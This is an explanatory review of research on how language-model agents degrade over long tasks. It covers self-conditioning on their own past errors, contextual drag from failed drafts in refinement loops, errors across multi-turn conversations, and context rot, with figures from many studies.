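Success rates on tasks of different lengths are hard to interpret as evidence that past errors make the next one more likely. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the task length it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR found a bigger gap, with the 80% length four to six times shorter than the 50% length. That seems to mean that the risk falls as a task goes on, and Ord later came to agree.

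In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that the curve isn't enough to settle the question, because the mix of easy and hard tasks can flatten it even if the risk is constant or rising within every task. The same mix also distorts Adnan and Kuhn's decay curve.

Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task succeeds. If the risk rises, the long run should succeed less often than both short runs do. In METR's earlier data release, the estimates for all five frontier models pointed to a rising risk. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the risk could also appear to rise if human time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty.

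Two other studies look at this more directly, though neither isolates the effect of past errors. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Some of this drop may come from single early errors that persisted, since a wrong account balance makes every later balance wrong too. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would succeed on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in an error after making it. That is plausible, but the long tasks may also contain harder steps.

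### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues built a task that removes most of these complications. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the dictionary gives 46 for "alone", −64 for "doubt" and 84 for "adult", and the model receives the words in that order, it should report 46, −18 and 66.

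The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and its steps are easy. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, models were nearly perfect at both. They did worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

The main measure is turn accuracy, the share of turns on which the model updates its total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. A model that reports −28 instead of −18 on the second turn and then correctly updates −28 to 56 on the third has made only one error. A fall in turn accuracy therefore reflects new mistakes rather than an old one carried forward.

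The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models from Alibaba and Google, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models went more turns before their first error. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right. By the formula, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn.

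Self-conditioning can't explain those broken runs, since each run counts only up to its first error. But turn accuracy also kept falling as the conversation went on. The context was getting longer and filling up with wrong answers, and either change could have caused the decline.

To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Let $a_1$ be accuracy on the first turn, and $a_{100}(e)$ accuracy on turn 100 when a share $e$ of the earlier answers is wrong. The total fall then splits into two parts:

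$$a_1 - a_{100}(e) = \underbrace{a_1 - a_{100}(0)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{a_{100}(0) - a_{100}(e)}_{\text{past errors}}.$$

If the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. Any further drop at turn 100 when the history does contain errors must come from those errors, because the number and format of the earlier answers are the same.

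Both the length of the history and the errors in it reduced accuracy. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, and their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Greater model size helped only with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as errors increased.

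A simple invented model shows how this could feed on itself. Suppose the error rate is 4% with a clean history and rises in proportion to the share $h$ of earlier answers that are wrong, so that it equals $0.04 + kh$. In the long run $h$ settles where it equals the error rate itself, at

$$h^* = \frac{0.04}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.5$, the expected error rate rises from 4% to about 7.3% by turn 11 and 7.8% by turn 101, approaching a limit of 8%. With $k = 0.8$, the limit is 20%. The model's basic ability stays the same, and a fresh start would bring the rate back to 4%.

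### What helped and what didn't

Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their last total before each update and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. In early turns, this helped Gemma3 models that also reasoned step by step. But the checking used so much text that they ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they write out extended reasoning before answering, gained almost nothing. They often made mistakes in the check itself, including arithmetic errors while recalculating.

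Deleting old turns worked better. With Gemma3 12B, the fewer recent turns the context kept, the longer the model remained accurate. This fits self-conditioning but isn't a clean test of it, since a smaller window also shortens the context. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. (Mittal found that shortening the history made performance decline faster, a result that belongs with the discussion of long contexts.)

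Taking a majority vote over several answers on each turn helped only slightly. In the Gemma3 models, step-by-step reasoning did not stop past errors from making later ones more likely, though this was hard to test fairly. Changing only the final answers in the history would have left reasoning that contradicted those answers, so the experimenters used a program to write faulty reasoning that matched them.

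Thinking mode removed the effect of past errors. The Qwen3 thinking models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This is probably partly because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. All the earlier words were still in the context, so a model could work out the total without relying on its previous answers.

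Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly managed at most six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-rate formula, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. The pattern was similar in a version of the task that used matrix multiplication. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

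Failed drafts still bias models in thinking mode, as the next section describes. Ignoring old answers is a good strategy when the task is to add up a list, but in a refinement loop the model has to read the old draft to revise it.

### Signs of it in agents' failures

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading failed runs that other researchers had already annotated. The agent's own earlier mistakes seemed to have led to roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

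These figures show that agents often repeat themselves when they fail, but they are weak evidence about why. An agent that can't solve a problem may try the same thing again because it has no better idea, and nobody ran these agents from the same point with a clean history. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement.

### Why would a model continue its own mistakes?

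Sinha and colleagues propose that self-conditioning comes from how language models are trained, which is mostly by predicting the next piece of text from what came before. If a context contains many wrong answers, another wrong answer may be the most likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why making a model larger doesn't reduce self-conditioning.

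Models imitate the form of earlier replies in their context. In the running-sum task, models stopped reasoning step by step when earlier turns showed only answers, even though the instructions still asked for reasoning. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests assistants on video and audio, reports a similar effect. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with the correct answers, which were usually shorter, the model quickly adopted that style. Its scores sometimes improved, but not always noticeably.

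It is less clear that models make new errors by imitating past ones. A wrong total looks just like a right one, so a model can only recognize it by noticing that it doesn't follow from the words. A faulty history might also do harm by leaving the model unsure whether to continue from the last written total or go back to the correct one. The results with edited histories are consistent with both explanations.

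Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking models resisted the effect. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, may weaken its habit of continuing the text. The other is that the program removes reasoning from earlier turns from the context, so the model approaches each turn more independently.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them. Small open models did worse almost steadily as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not fix this, but adding made-up errors to the training conversations made performance under bad contexts 43–60% better than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The models apparently needed practice at reaching right answers from a bad starting point, as well as rewards for giving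 them.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that a model trained to continue from the opening part of failed reasoning becomes better at recovering from a misleading start. This result and the earlier one both suggest that training can change how a model responds to its past errors. They fit the imitation account, but they would also fit a model that had never learned to check what it had already written.

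Within a single stretch of reasoning, a model that falls into a wrong pattern also tends to return to the same mistaken step several times, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). The paper suggests that this may happen partly because the model learns from its own "confused" text, but leaves the question to future work.

### Follow-ups and newer models

The closest follow-up is *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), which gave Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger task of up to 400 steps that included numbering each record. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one of its past numbers by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected itself. When a reminder of the true number preceded every later message, the model returned to the correct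 numbering in all 20 runs, usually on the next step.

This shows how persistently a model can reuse a wrong value from its own history, but Sinha and colleagues measured something slightly different. Under their scoring, a model that counts correctly from a wrong number makes no new errors.

Serval's results also show that something besides past errors makes late steps worse. The model had to flag records it had seen before, and its errors on this task became several times more frequent after step 200. The error rate rose even among steps with an error-free history, from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385 on one machine. These counts are small, but a second machine gave nearly the same result.

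Other studies from 2026 remove or replace a model's earlier replies without controlling how many of them are wrong. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks whose details arrived over several messages. It then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with one as long as the original reply, so shortening the context did not explain the gain.

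The average effect can be small even when the effect in particular conversations is large. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, and neutralised one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these changes improved the result. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the conversations were chosen for their poor results and each offered several chances to improve. Neutralising a single reply usually made no difference.

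*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 48 tasks, with and without its own earlier replies in the context. In 34 cases the model succeeded only without those replies, and in five only with them.

The effect of the history can also depend on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares how nine models perform when they read their own earlier radio messages and when they read the real controller's. On average, reading the real controller's messages made no significant difference on one measure of similarity to the controller. But with one overly detailed prompt, the models that read their own messages diverged from the controller within ten turns and never recovered. In one exchange, the model answered "Roger" three turns in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility. It made the handoff correctly when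 given the real controller's earlier messages.

None of these studies repeats the controlled-error experiment on the strongest models of late 2026, which still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write programs that simulate 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on one task at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Running the same model inside a coding agent reduced the decline. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of past errors from the difficulty of connecting more steps.

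### What changes when the environment answers back

In the running-sum task, the model gets no signal when a total is wrong, whereas a refinement loop with good environmental feedback provides one. An error marked as wrong in the context may have a different effect from one that passes as a normal answer.

A record of past errors may even help an agent recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The paper concludes that agents benefit from the experience. But some types of error may be easy to recover from, in which case an agent would tend to recover both times without learning anything.

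The second difference is that an error in a loop usually also exists outside the conversation history. Correcting the history removes an error in the running total, which exists only there, but a coding agent's bug is also in a file and remains there after the correction.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how changing an agent's history affects its work after an error. They froze agents partway through planning tasks, after each had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point with different versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few unfinished entries that ended up correct.

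| What the model read | Score |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The original history and a neutral note | 51% |
| The original history and a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
| A history edited to show that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last version performed worst, although it looked the cleanest. It contained the right value but also implied that the entry needed no further work. Much of the truthful note's benefit came from supplying the answer. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect, so simply labelling past mistakes may not be enough.

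In a second experiment, agents had just tried to change data in a simulated set of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether the change had gone through and whether the history reported success or failure. When the change had gone through, models completed 49% of tasks after a success message and 38% after a failure message. When it had not, they completed 28% after a success message and 45% after a failure message.

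Removing past errors from a refinement loop's context is safe only if what remains still describes the current draft accurately. Jiang and colleagues met this condition because their deletions left the current draft and its feedback in place.

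## How a failed draft pulls the next attempt towards the same error

A refinement loop can drop its history, but it usually has to keep the current draft because the model is revising it. If that draft is wrong, the model reads a complete failed solution just before writing its next one. This makes similar errors more likely in the new attempt, an effect called contextual drag.

With self-conditioning, as in the running-sum task, the model reads errors from earlier steps while working on a new one. With contextual drag, it reads a failed attempt at the same problem and can reuse that attempt's plan, intermediate results and answer.

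### Accuracy with zero, one and two wrong drafts

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) measured the effect in 11 models on eight tasks. Four were the 2024 and 2025 editions of the maths contests AIME and HMMT. The others were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a corrected version of MMLU, the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, and CRUXEval-I, where the model must find an input that makes a short Python function return a given output.

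For each task, Cheng and colleagues had eight open models solve every problem unaided, then used drafts from the best three. They kept only the problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, 21 of the 30 from HMMT 2025, and 653 of 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles. Each model then tried each problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft, and with two wrong drafts. They instructed the model to check any draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the maths contest problems.

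The table shows some of the results, as percentages of right answers.

| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Nemotron 32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5, HMMT 2025 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HMMT 2025 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, HMMT 2024 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
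| GPT-OSS-120B, CRUXEval-I | 89.2 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, Game of 24 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 58.9 | 22.7 | 12.8 |

One wrong draft typically lowered the open models' scores on the maths contests by 10 to 20 percentage points. The scores of GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two open models from OpenAI, fell much more. Its MMLU result is the clearest sign that the drafts did more than distract it. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, but with two wrong drafts the model was right only half as often, so the drafts must have steered it towards particular wrong answers.

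A few weak models did slightly better on HMMT 2024 when given wrong drafts. Stronger models had written those drafts, and a stronger model's failed solution may contain steps that a weaker one would not have found.

One wrong draft lowered the strongest models' scores only a little, by an average of about three points for GPT-5 and two for Gemini 3 Pro over the four contests. Six of the twelve figures for Gemini 3 Pro are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some may be copying errors. On HMMT 2025, GPT-5 gave 21 fewer right answers out of 336, a drop that could come from just two problems. Much stronger models have since appeared, and the effect may be even smaller in them.

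That extrapolation is uncertain because the problems were hard only for the open models. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the HMMT 2025 problems unaided, and a model that can easily solve a problem has little need to rely on someone else's solution. The test doesn't show how a failed draft affects such a model on problems that are hard for it, which is the usual situation in a long loop.

The drafts also often came from models other than the one being tested. Three models supplied the drafts, and GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5 and the Gemini models were not among them, so the results for these models show how they respond to another model's failed draft.

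Extra attempts made up for the effect of a wrong draft in some models but not in others. With a wrong draft in the context, GPT-OSS-20B solved 40% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in five attempts, compared with 83% without one. Nemotron 32B, an open model from Nvidia, gave right answers less often with a wrong draft, but the share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts fell only from 100% to 94%.

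### Measuring the pull in the Game of 24

Cheng and colleagues tested whether new errors resemble the old ones, since a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show this. They used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Every answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other.

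Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed draft is $3\times((6+4)+2)$, which equals 36. One new answer, $3\times((6+4)-2)=24$, is at distance 1 from the draft because it relabels a single node, changing the outer plus to a minus. Another, $(6\times4)\times(3-2)=24$, is at distance 5 because it requires deleting the 3 and the outer plus, changing the inner plus to a multiplication, and inserting a minus and a 3.

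Across the models, answers written after reading a wrong draft were significantly closer to that draft than answers written without one. This was also true when the models read two drafts and distance was measured to the nearer one, and when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas.

A small distance isn't bad in itself. Revision is meant to keep the good parts of a draft, and in the example the closest answer is right. The measurement shows that models keep much of the draft's structure, and the accuracy figures show that they do worse when they keep it. Neither result shows that the parts they keep are the ones that were wrong.

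### A loop that loses to voting

Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a real loop, where each answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next round. Averaged across 16 runs, accuracy fell gradually over the rounds. When they instead sampled independent answers from the same model and took the most common one, accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers.

This comparison slightly favours voting, because voting pools all the answers while the loop returns only its last one. But pooling can't explain why the loop's last answer was worse than its first draft.

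The correction and corruption rates can. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B was right 17.5% of the time after reading a wrong draft and 73.1% after reading a right one. That makes $c = 0.175$ and $g = 0.269$, so accuracy should settle at

$$p^* = \frac{0.175}{0.175+0.269} \approx 0.39.$$

The recursion predicts that accuracy will fall from 0.52 to 0.46 after one round and to 0.43 after two. It also predicts a decline on the other three contests. These forecasts are rough because the two rates come from drafts that other models wrote.

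The calculation also measures contextual drag. If the model completely ignored a wrong draft, it would succeed as often as on a fresh attempt, so $c$ would be 0.52. Reading the draft cuts that to a third. For this model on these problems, throwing away a draft known to be wrong is much better than revising it.

### Does it help to know that the draft is wrong?

One objection is that the draft misled the model because nobody had labeled the draft as wrong. The model might have done fine with that information, which a failed test would normally provide.

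Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the one-draft test with a prompt that said several times that the draft's answer was incorrect and warned the model not to copy it. They also ran a version that didn't ask the model to check the draft. The table gives the results on HMMT 2025.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, no request to check | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
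|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 42.3 | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Nemotron 32B | 80.4 | 67.6 | 65.5 | 77.1 |
| Nemotron 7B | 63.1 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.7 | 40.8 | 36.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.3 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

The label helped the Nemotron models a lot. Nemotron 32B regained more than half of the accuracy it had lost on every task. But no model in the table got back to its accuracy without a draft, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. On AIME 2024 it scored 66.3% with no draft, 43.8% with a wrong draft and 25.0% with a wrong draft that carried the label.

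The main exception was MMLU, where five of the six models scored higher with a wrong draft labelled as such than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that MMLU tests knowledge more than reasoning. Another, simpler reason is that its questions are multiple-choice, so learning that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from.

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's collapse depended on the instruction to check the draft. Without it, the model scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 instead of 17.5%, so the drop from its unaided accuracy was about 11 points rather than 34. Checking was not always harmful, and it raised the GPQA scores of Nemotron 32B and Qwen3 32B by 10 points or more. I suspect the GPT-OSS models focused on examining the draft and put too little effort into solving the problem again. That would fit GPT-OSS-120B's poor results with the labelled prompt, which also told the models to look through the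 draft for the mistake.

Some models recognize that a draft is wrong and still do badly. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 in the runs where it had correctly declared the draft wrong, compared with 51.9% unaided. By that measure, about two thirds of its loss remained even when it had caught the error. On the other contests, the share remaining ranged from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

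Nemotron 32B scored 93.3% in such runs, above its unaided 83.8%. The wrong draft may not have caused this gain, because a model is more likely to catch an error when the problem is easy for it or the run is going well. The same selection should also raise GPT-OSS-20B's score, which makes its low score more convincing.

### The same pull in code

Refinement loops usually run something to check whether an attempt worked. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested this kind of loop with small coding models. When a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight retries. The retry prompt contained either the task alone or the task with the failed program and varying amounts of feedback. The table shows the percentage of 378 Python tasks that each size of Qwen2.5-Coder eventually solved.

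| Contents of the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did best when the prompt left out their previous attempts. For the 7B model, the differences were too small to be meaningful. When the prompt included a failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when it contained only the task.

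Retrying with test output appears to raise the smallest model's success rate by 12.2 points over no retries, but the rate is 6.1 points lower than when the model is simply asked again.

Verma also checked whether any extra code in the prompt would be as harmful. Adding two solved examples from other tasks made no significant difference, so the harm seems to come from the failed program and not just from a longer prompt.

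The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as models improved, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B to 1.9 for Qwen 7B. Verma attributes this to a better model's failed draft being a better starting point. Part of the trend is arithmetic, because a better model fails fewer tasks at first and so has fewer on which the penalty can apply. As a share of the tasks that failed at first, the penalty was about 17% for both DeepSeek 1.3B and Qwen 3B, and about 7% for Qwen 7B. By this measure, the penalty still shrank, but only among the strongest of these models, and all of them are very small by current standards.

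Even a correct draft can make later attempts less varied. Nam and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct but unusual solutions to five programming problems, presented as its own earlier replies. On three of the problems, the model then wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. One problem asked whether a three-letter string could be put in order with at most one swap. Claude had originally counted the letters that were out of place, but after seeing a solution that listed every possible input with its answer, it copied the list. In a refinement loop, this would leave the model with fewer different ideas to try if its current approach failed.

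### Answers given too early

A related problem appears in ordinary conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 600 tasks that models could do well from a single instruction. Each instruction was split into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than with the full instruction. When all the pieces were put into one message, performance was almost as high as with the full instruction, so the splitting had lost little information.

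Models often answered before they had the information they needed, then built on that answer when more information arrived. On coding and maths tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the exchange, against 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. A conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so models that answered early had more chances to succeed, yet they succeeded less often. However, the problems on which models answered early may have been different from the ones on which they waited. Answers also grew longer as conversations went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, which suggests that they still contained parts of earlier guesses.

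I think the best evidence that the earlier conversation does harm comes from a smaller test in which the user ended by repeating all the requirements in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received the same requirements in a single message with no conversation before it.

It is less clear how much of the 39% drop comes from the model's own answers. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with neutral text in the same set-up, scores rose only slightly on average. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. That explanation applies less well to a refinement loop, where the task is usually fully specified from the start.

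Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the accuracy drop had shrunk from 39% to 33% when Laban's team tested these models. Some lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

### Why doesn't thinking mode prevent it?

Thinking mode removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task. But all 11 of Cheng and colleagues' models reason at length before answering, and most of them still showed contextual drag. Both studies include Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, so differences between model families can't fully explain the conflicting results. Nobody has run the two tests side by side, and what follows is conjecture.

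The simplest explanation is that a model can ignore its old totals but not a draft it has to revise. The prompt in Cheng and colleagues' test even includes an instruction to read the draft closely, and the draft then becomes part of the material the model reasons about.

The difficulty of the task probably matters too. A thinking model can add a list of numbers correctly and confidently whatever is in its context. On a competition problem, it may have no equally reliable approach of its own, so it may follow the one already in the draft.

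A third possibility is that a failed solution misleads the model more than a bare wrong total does because it contains an argument, though the evidence suggests that an argument isn't necessary. When Nam and colleagues inserted bare wrong numbers as the model's earlier answers to geometry problems, accuracy fell in all three of the large models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with a small thinking budget. However, nothing in those conversations indicated that the numbers were wrong.

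Cheng and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, which is that models learn in training to use coherent text in their context and that current architectures have no way to really reset after reading something. The training would also explain why correct drafts help models so much. This account would fit the results, but their experiments don't test it.

### Cleaning the draft, or learning to start afresh

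Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model uses it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes, then solves the problem with the rewritten version in its context. In the second, the model writes a plan from the problem alone, keeps only the draft's correct steps that fit the plan, and solves the problem using those steps.

Filtering was more reliable than rewriting, presumably because the draft doesn't influence the plan, whereas a model that rewrites a wrong draft is still pulled towards its errors. Qwen3 32B scored 57.6% on GPQA with no draft, 27.0% with a rewritten draft and 58.4% with a filtered one. Some wrong drafts evidently contained useful material, since Nemotron 32B scored 80.4% on HMMT 2025 with no draft and 92.0% with a filtered one. But with one wrong draft, filtering beat starting without a draft in only 19 of 48 combinations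 of model and task, none of them on MMLU or CRUXEval-I.

Rewriting takes two passes through the model and filtering takes three. Someone building a loop could use the same number of passes to make two or three fresh attempts. Filtering therefore has to beat three fresh attempts to justify the extra passes, but these results compare it with only one.

The other remedy is training, which Cheng and colleagues tested by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with incorrect ones. In each example, the model first checks the draft, then reuses its answer if it is correct or otherwise continues with a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. The table shows accuracy before and after training, and the level $p^*$ at which a loop with those rates would settle.

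| Contest | After a wrong draft | After a right draft | $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 → 40.6 | 73.1 → 50.6 | 39 → 45 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 → 20.7 | 73.6 → 49.0 | 41 → 29 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 → 19.2 | 70.3 → 44.9 | 31 → 26 |
| HMMT 2025 | 20.5 → 27.8 | 76.8 → 49.1 | 47 → 35 |

The training helped with wrong drafts on all four contests, though the gain was large only on AIME 2024. It also made the model much worse at using correct drafts. After training, the model was about as accurate with a correct AIME 2024 draft as with no draft. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised accuracy after a wrong draft by just 1.9 to 5.0 points.

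A model that can ignore a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Nam and colleagues found that their training on planted errors didn't reliably help models improve over their own repeated attempts.

Whether fallback training helps depends on the verifier. If the verifier stops the loop at the first correct draft, the model never has to revise one, so only the gains after wrong drafts matter. If the loop keeps revising correct drafts too, the calculated levels suggest that training would make results worse on three of the four contests.

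## Long contexts and long chains of steps as separate causes

Outputs can get worse over a loop even if no single earlier draft is misleading. Each round lengthens the context and adds another step that depends on the ones before. Either change could do harm, and because they normally happen together, a falling score doesn't show which one caused the drop.

### How a loop fills its context

Suppose the task description takes 500 tokens, and each round adds a 2,000-token program and a 3,000-token test log. The context holds 5,500 tokens after the first test run and 100,500 after the twentieth. To make the next fix, the model may need only the 30 tokens in the latest log that name the failed test and give the expected and actual values. Those tokens make up about 0.5% of the context after the first run and 0.03% after the twentieth. By then, much of the rest looks relevant but is out of date,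 including old versions of the program and error messages about bugs the model has already fixed.

Real runs get longer than this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run produces several hundred thousand tokens on average in ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program after observing how it behaves. That exceeds many models' context windows, the most text they can read at once.

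### Context rot

Context rot is the loss of performance as the context grows. It can begin long before the context window is full. Chroma's 2025 report *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input. In a typical loop, the task is at the beginning and the latest feedback is at the end, so the record of earlier attempts falls in the middle. If the finding carries over to these loops, a model would be more likely to overlook why an earlier draft failed than to overlook the latest test result.

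Longer tasks are usually harder too, so a good measurement of the effect of context length keeps the task fixed and adds text around it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this approach and defines a model's effective context length as the largest context at which it still meets a chosen reliability standard on a given kind of task. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that performance dropped even when the added text was blank space.

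Recent models are much better at finding things in long contexts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports results on a test where the model must pick out the right one of eight similar items in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges.

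Results on reasoning over long inputs are more mixed. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested two recent models on questions about graphs at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at all three lengths, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but an 11-point drop would matter if it were real. Even the shortest inputs were long, so these results don't show whether the models do better on short ones.

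The declines are larger when a model has to work out the result of many changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models on tasks such as tracking balls under swapped cups, or reading a series of code changes and writing out a few lines of the final file. Some models lost up to 80% of their performance between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly perfect on recall tests, but on three of the tracking tasks they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing.

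This test doesn't isolate context rot, because longer inputs in these tasks also contain more changes to follow. It also requires the model to reconstruct the file from the edits, which most coding agents can avoid by opening the current file.

### Long searches that end too early

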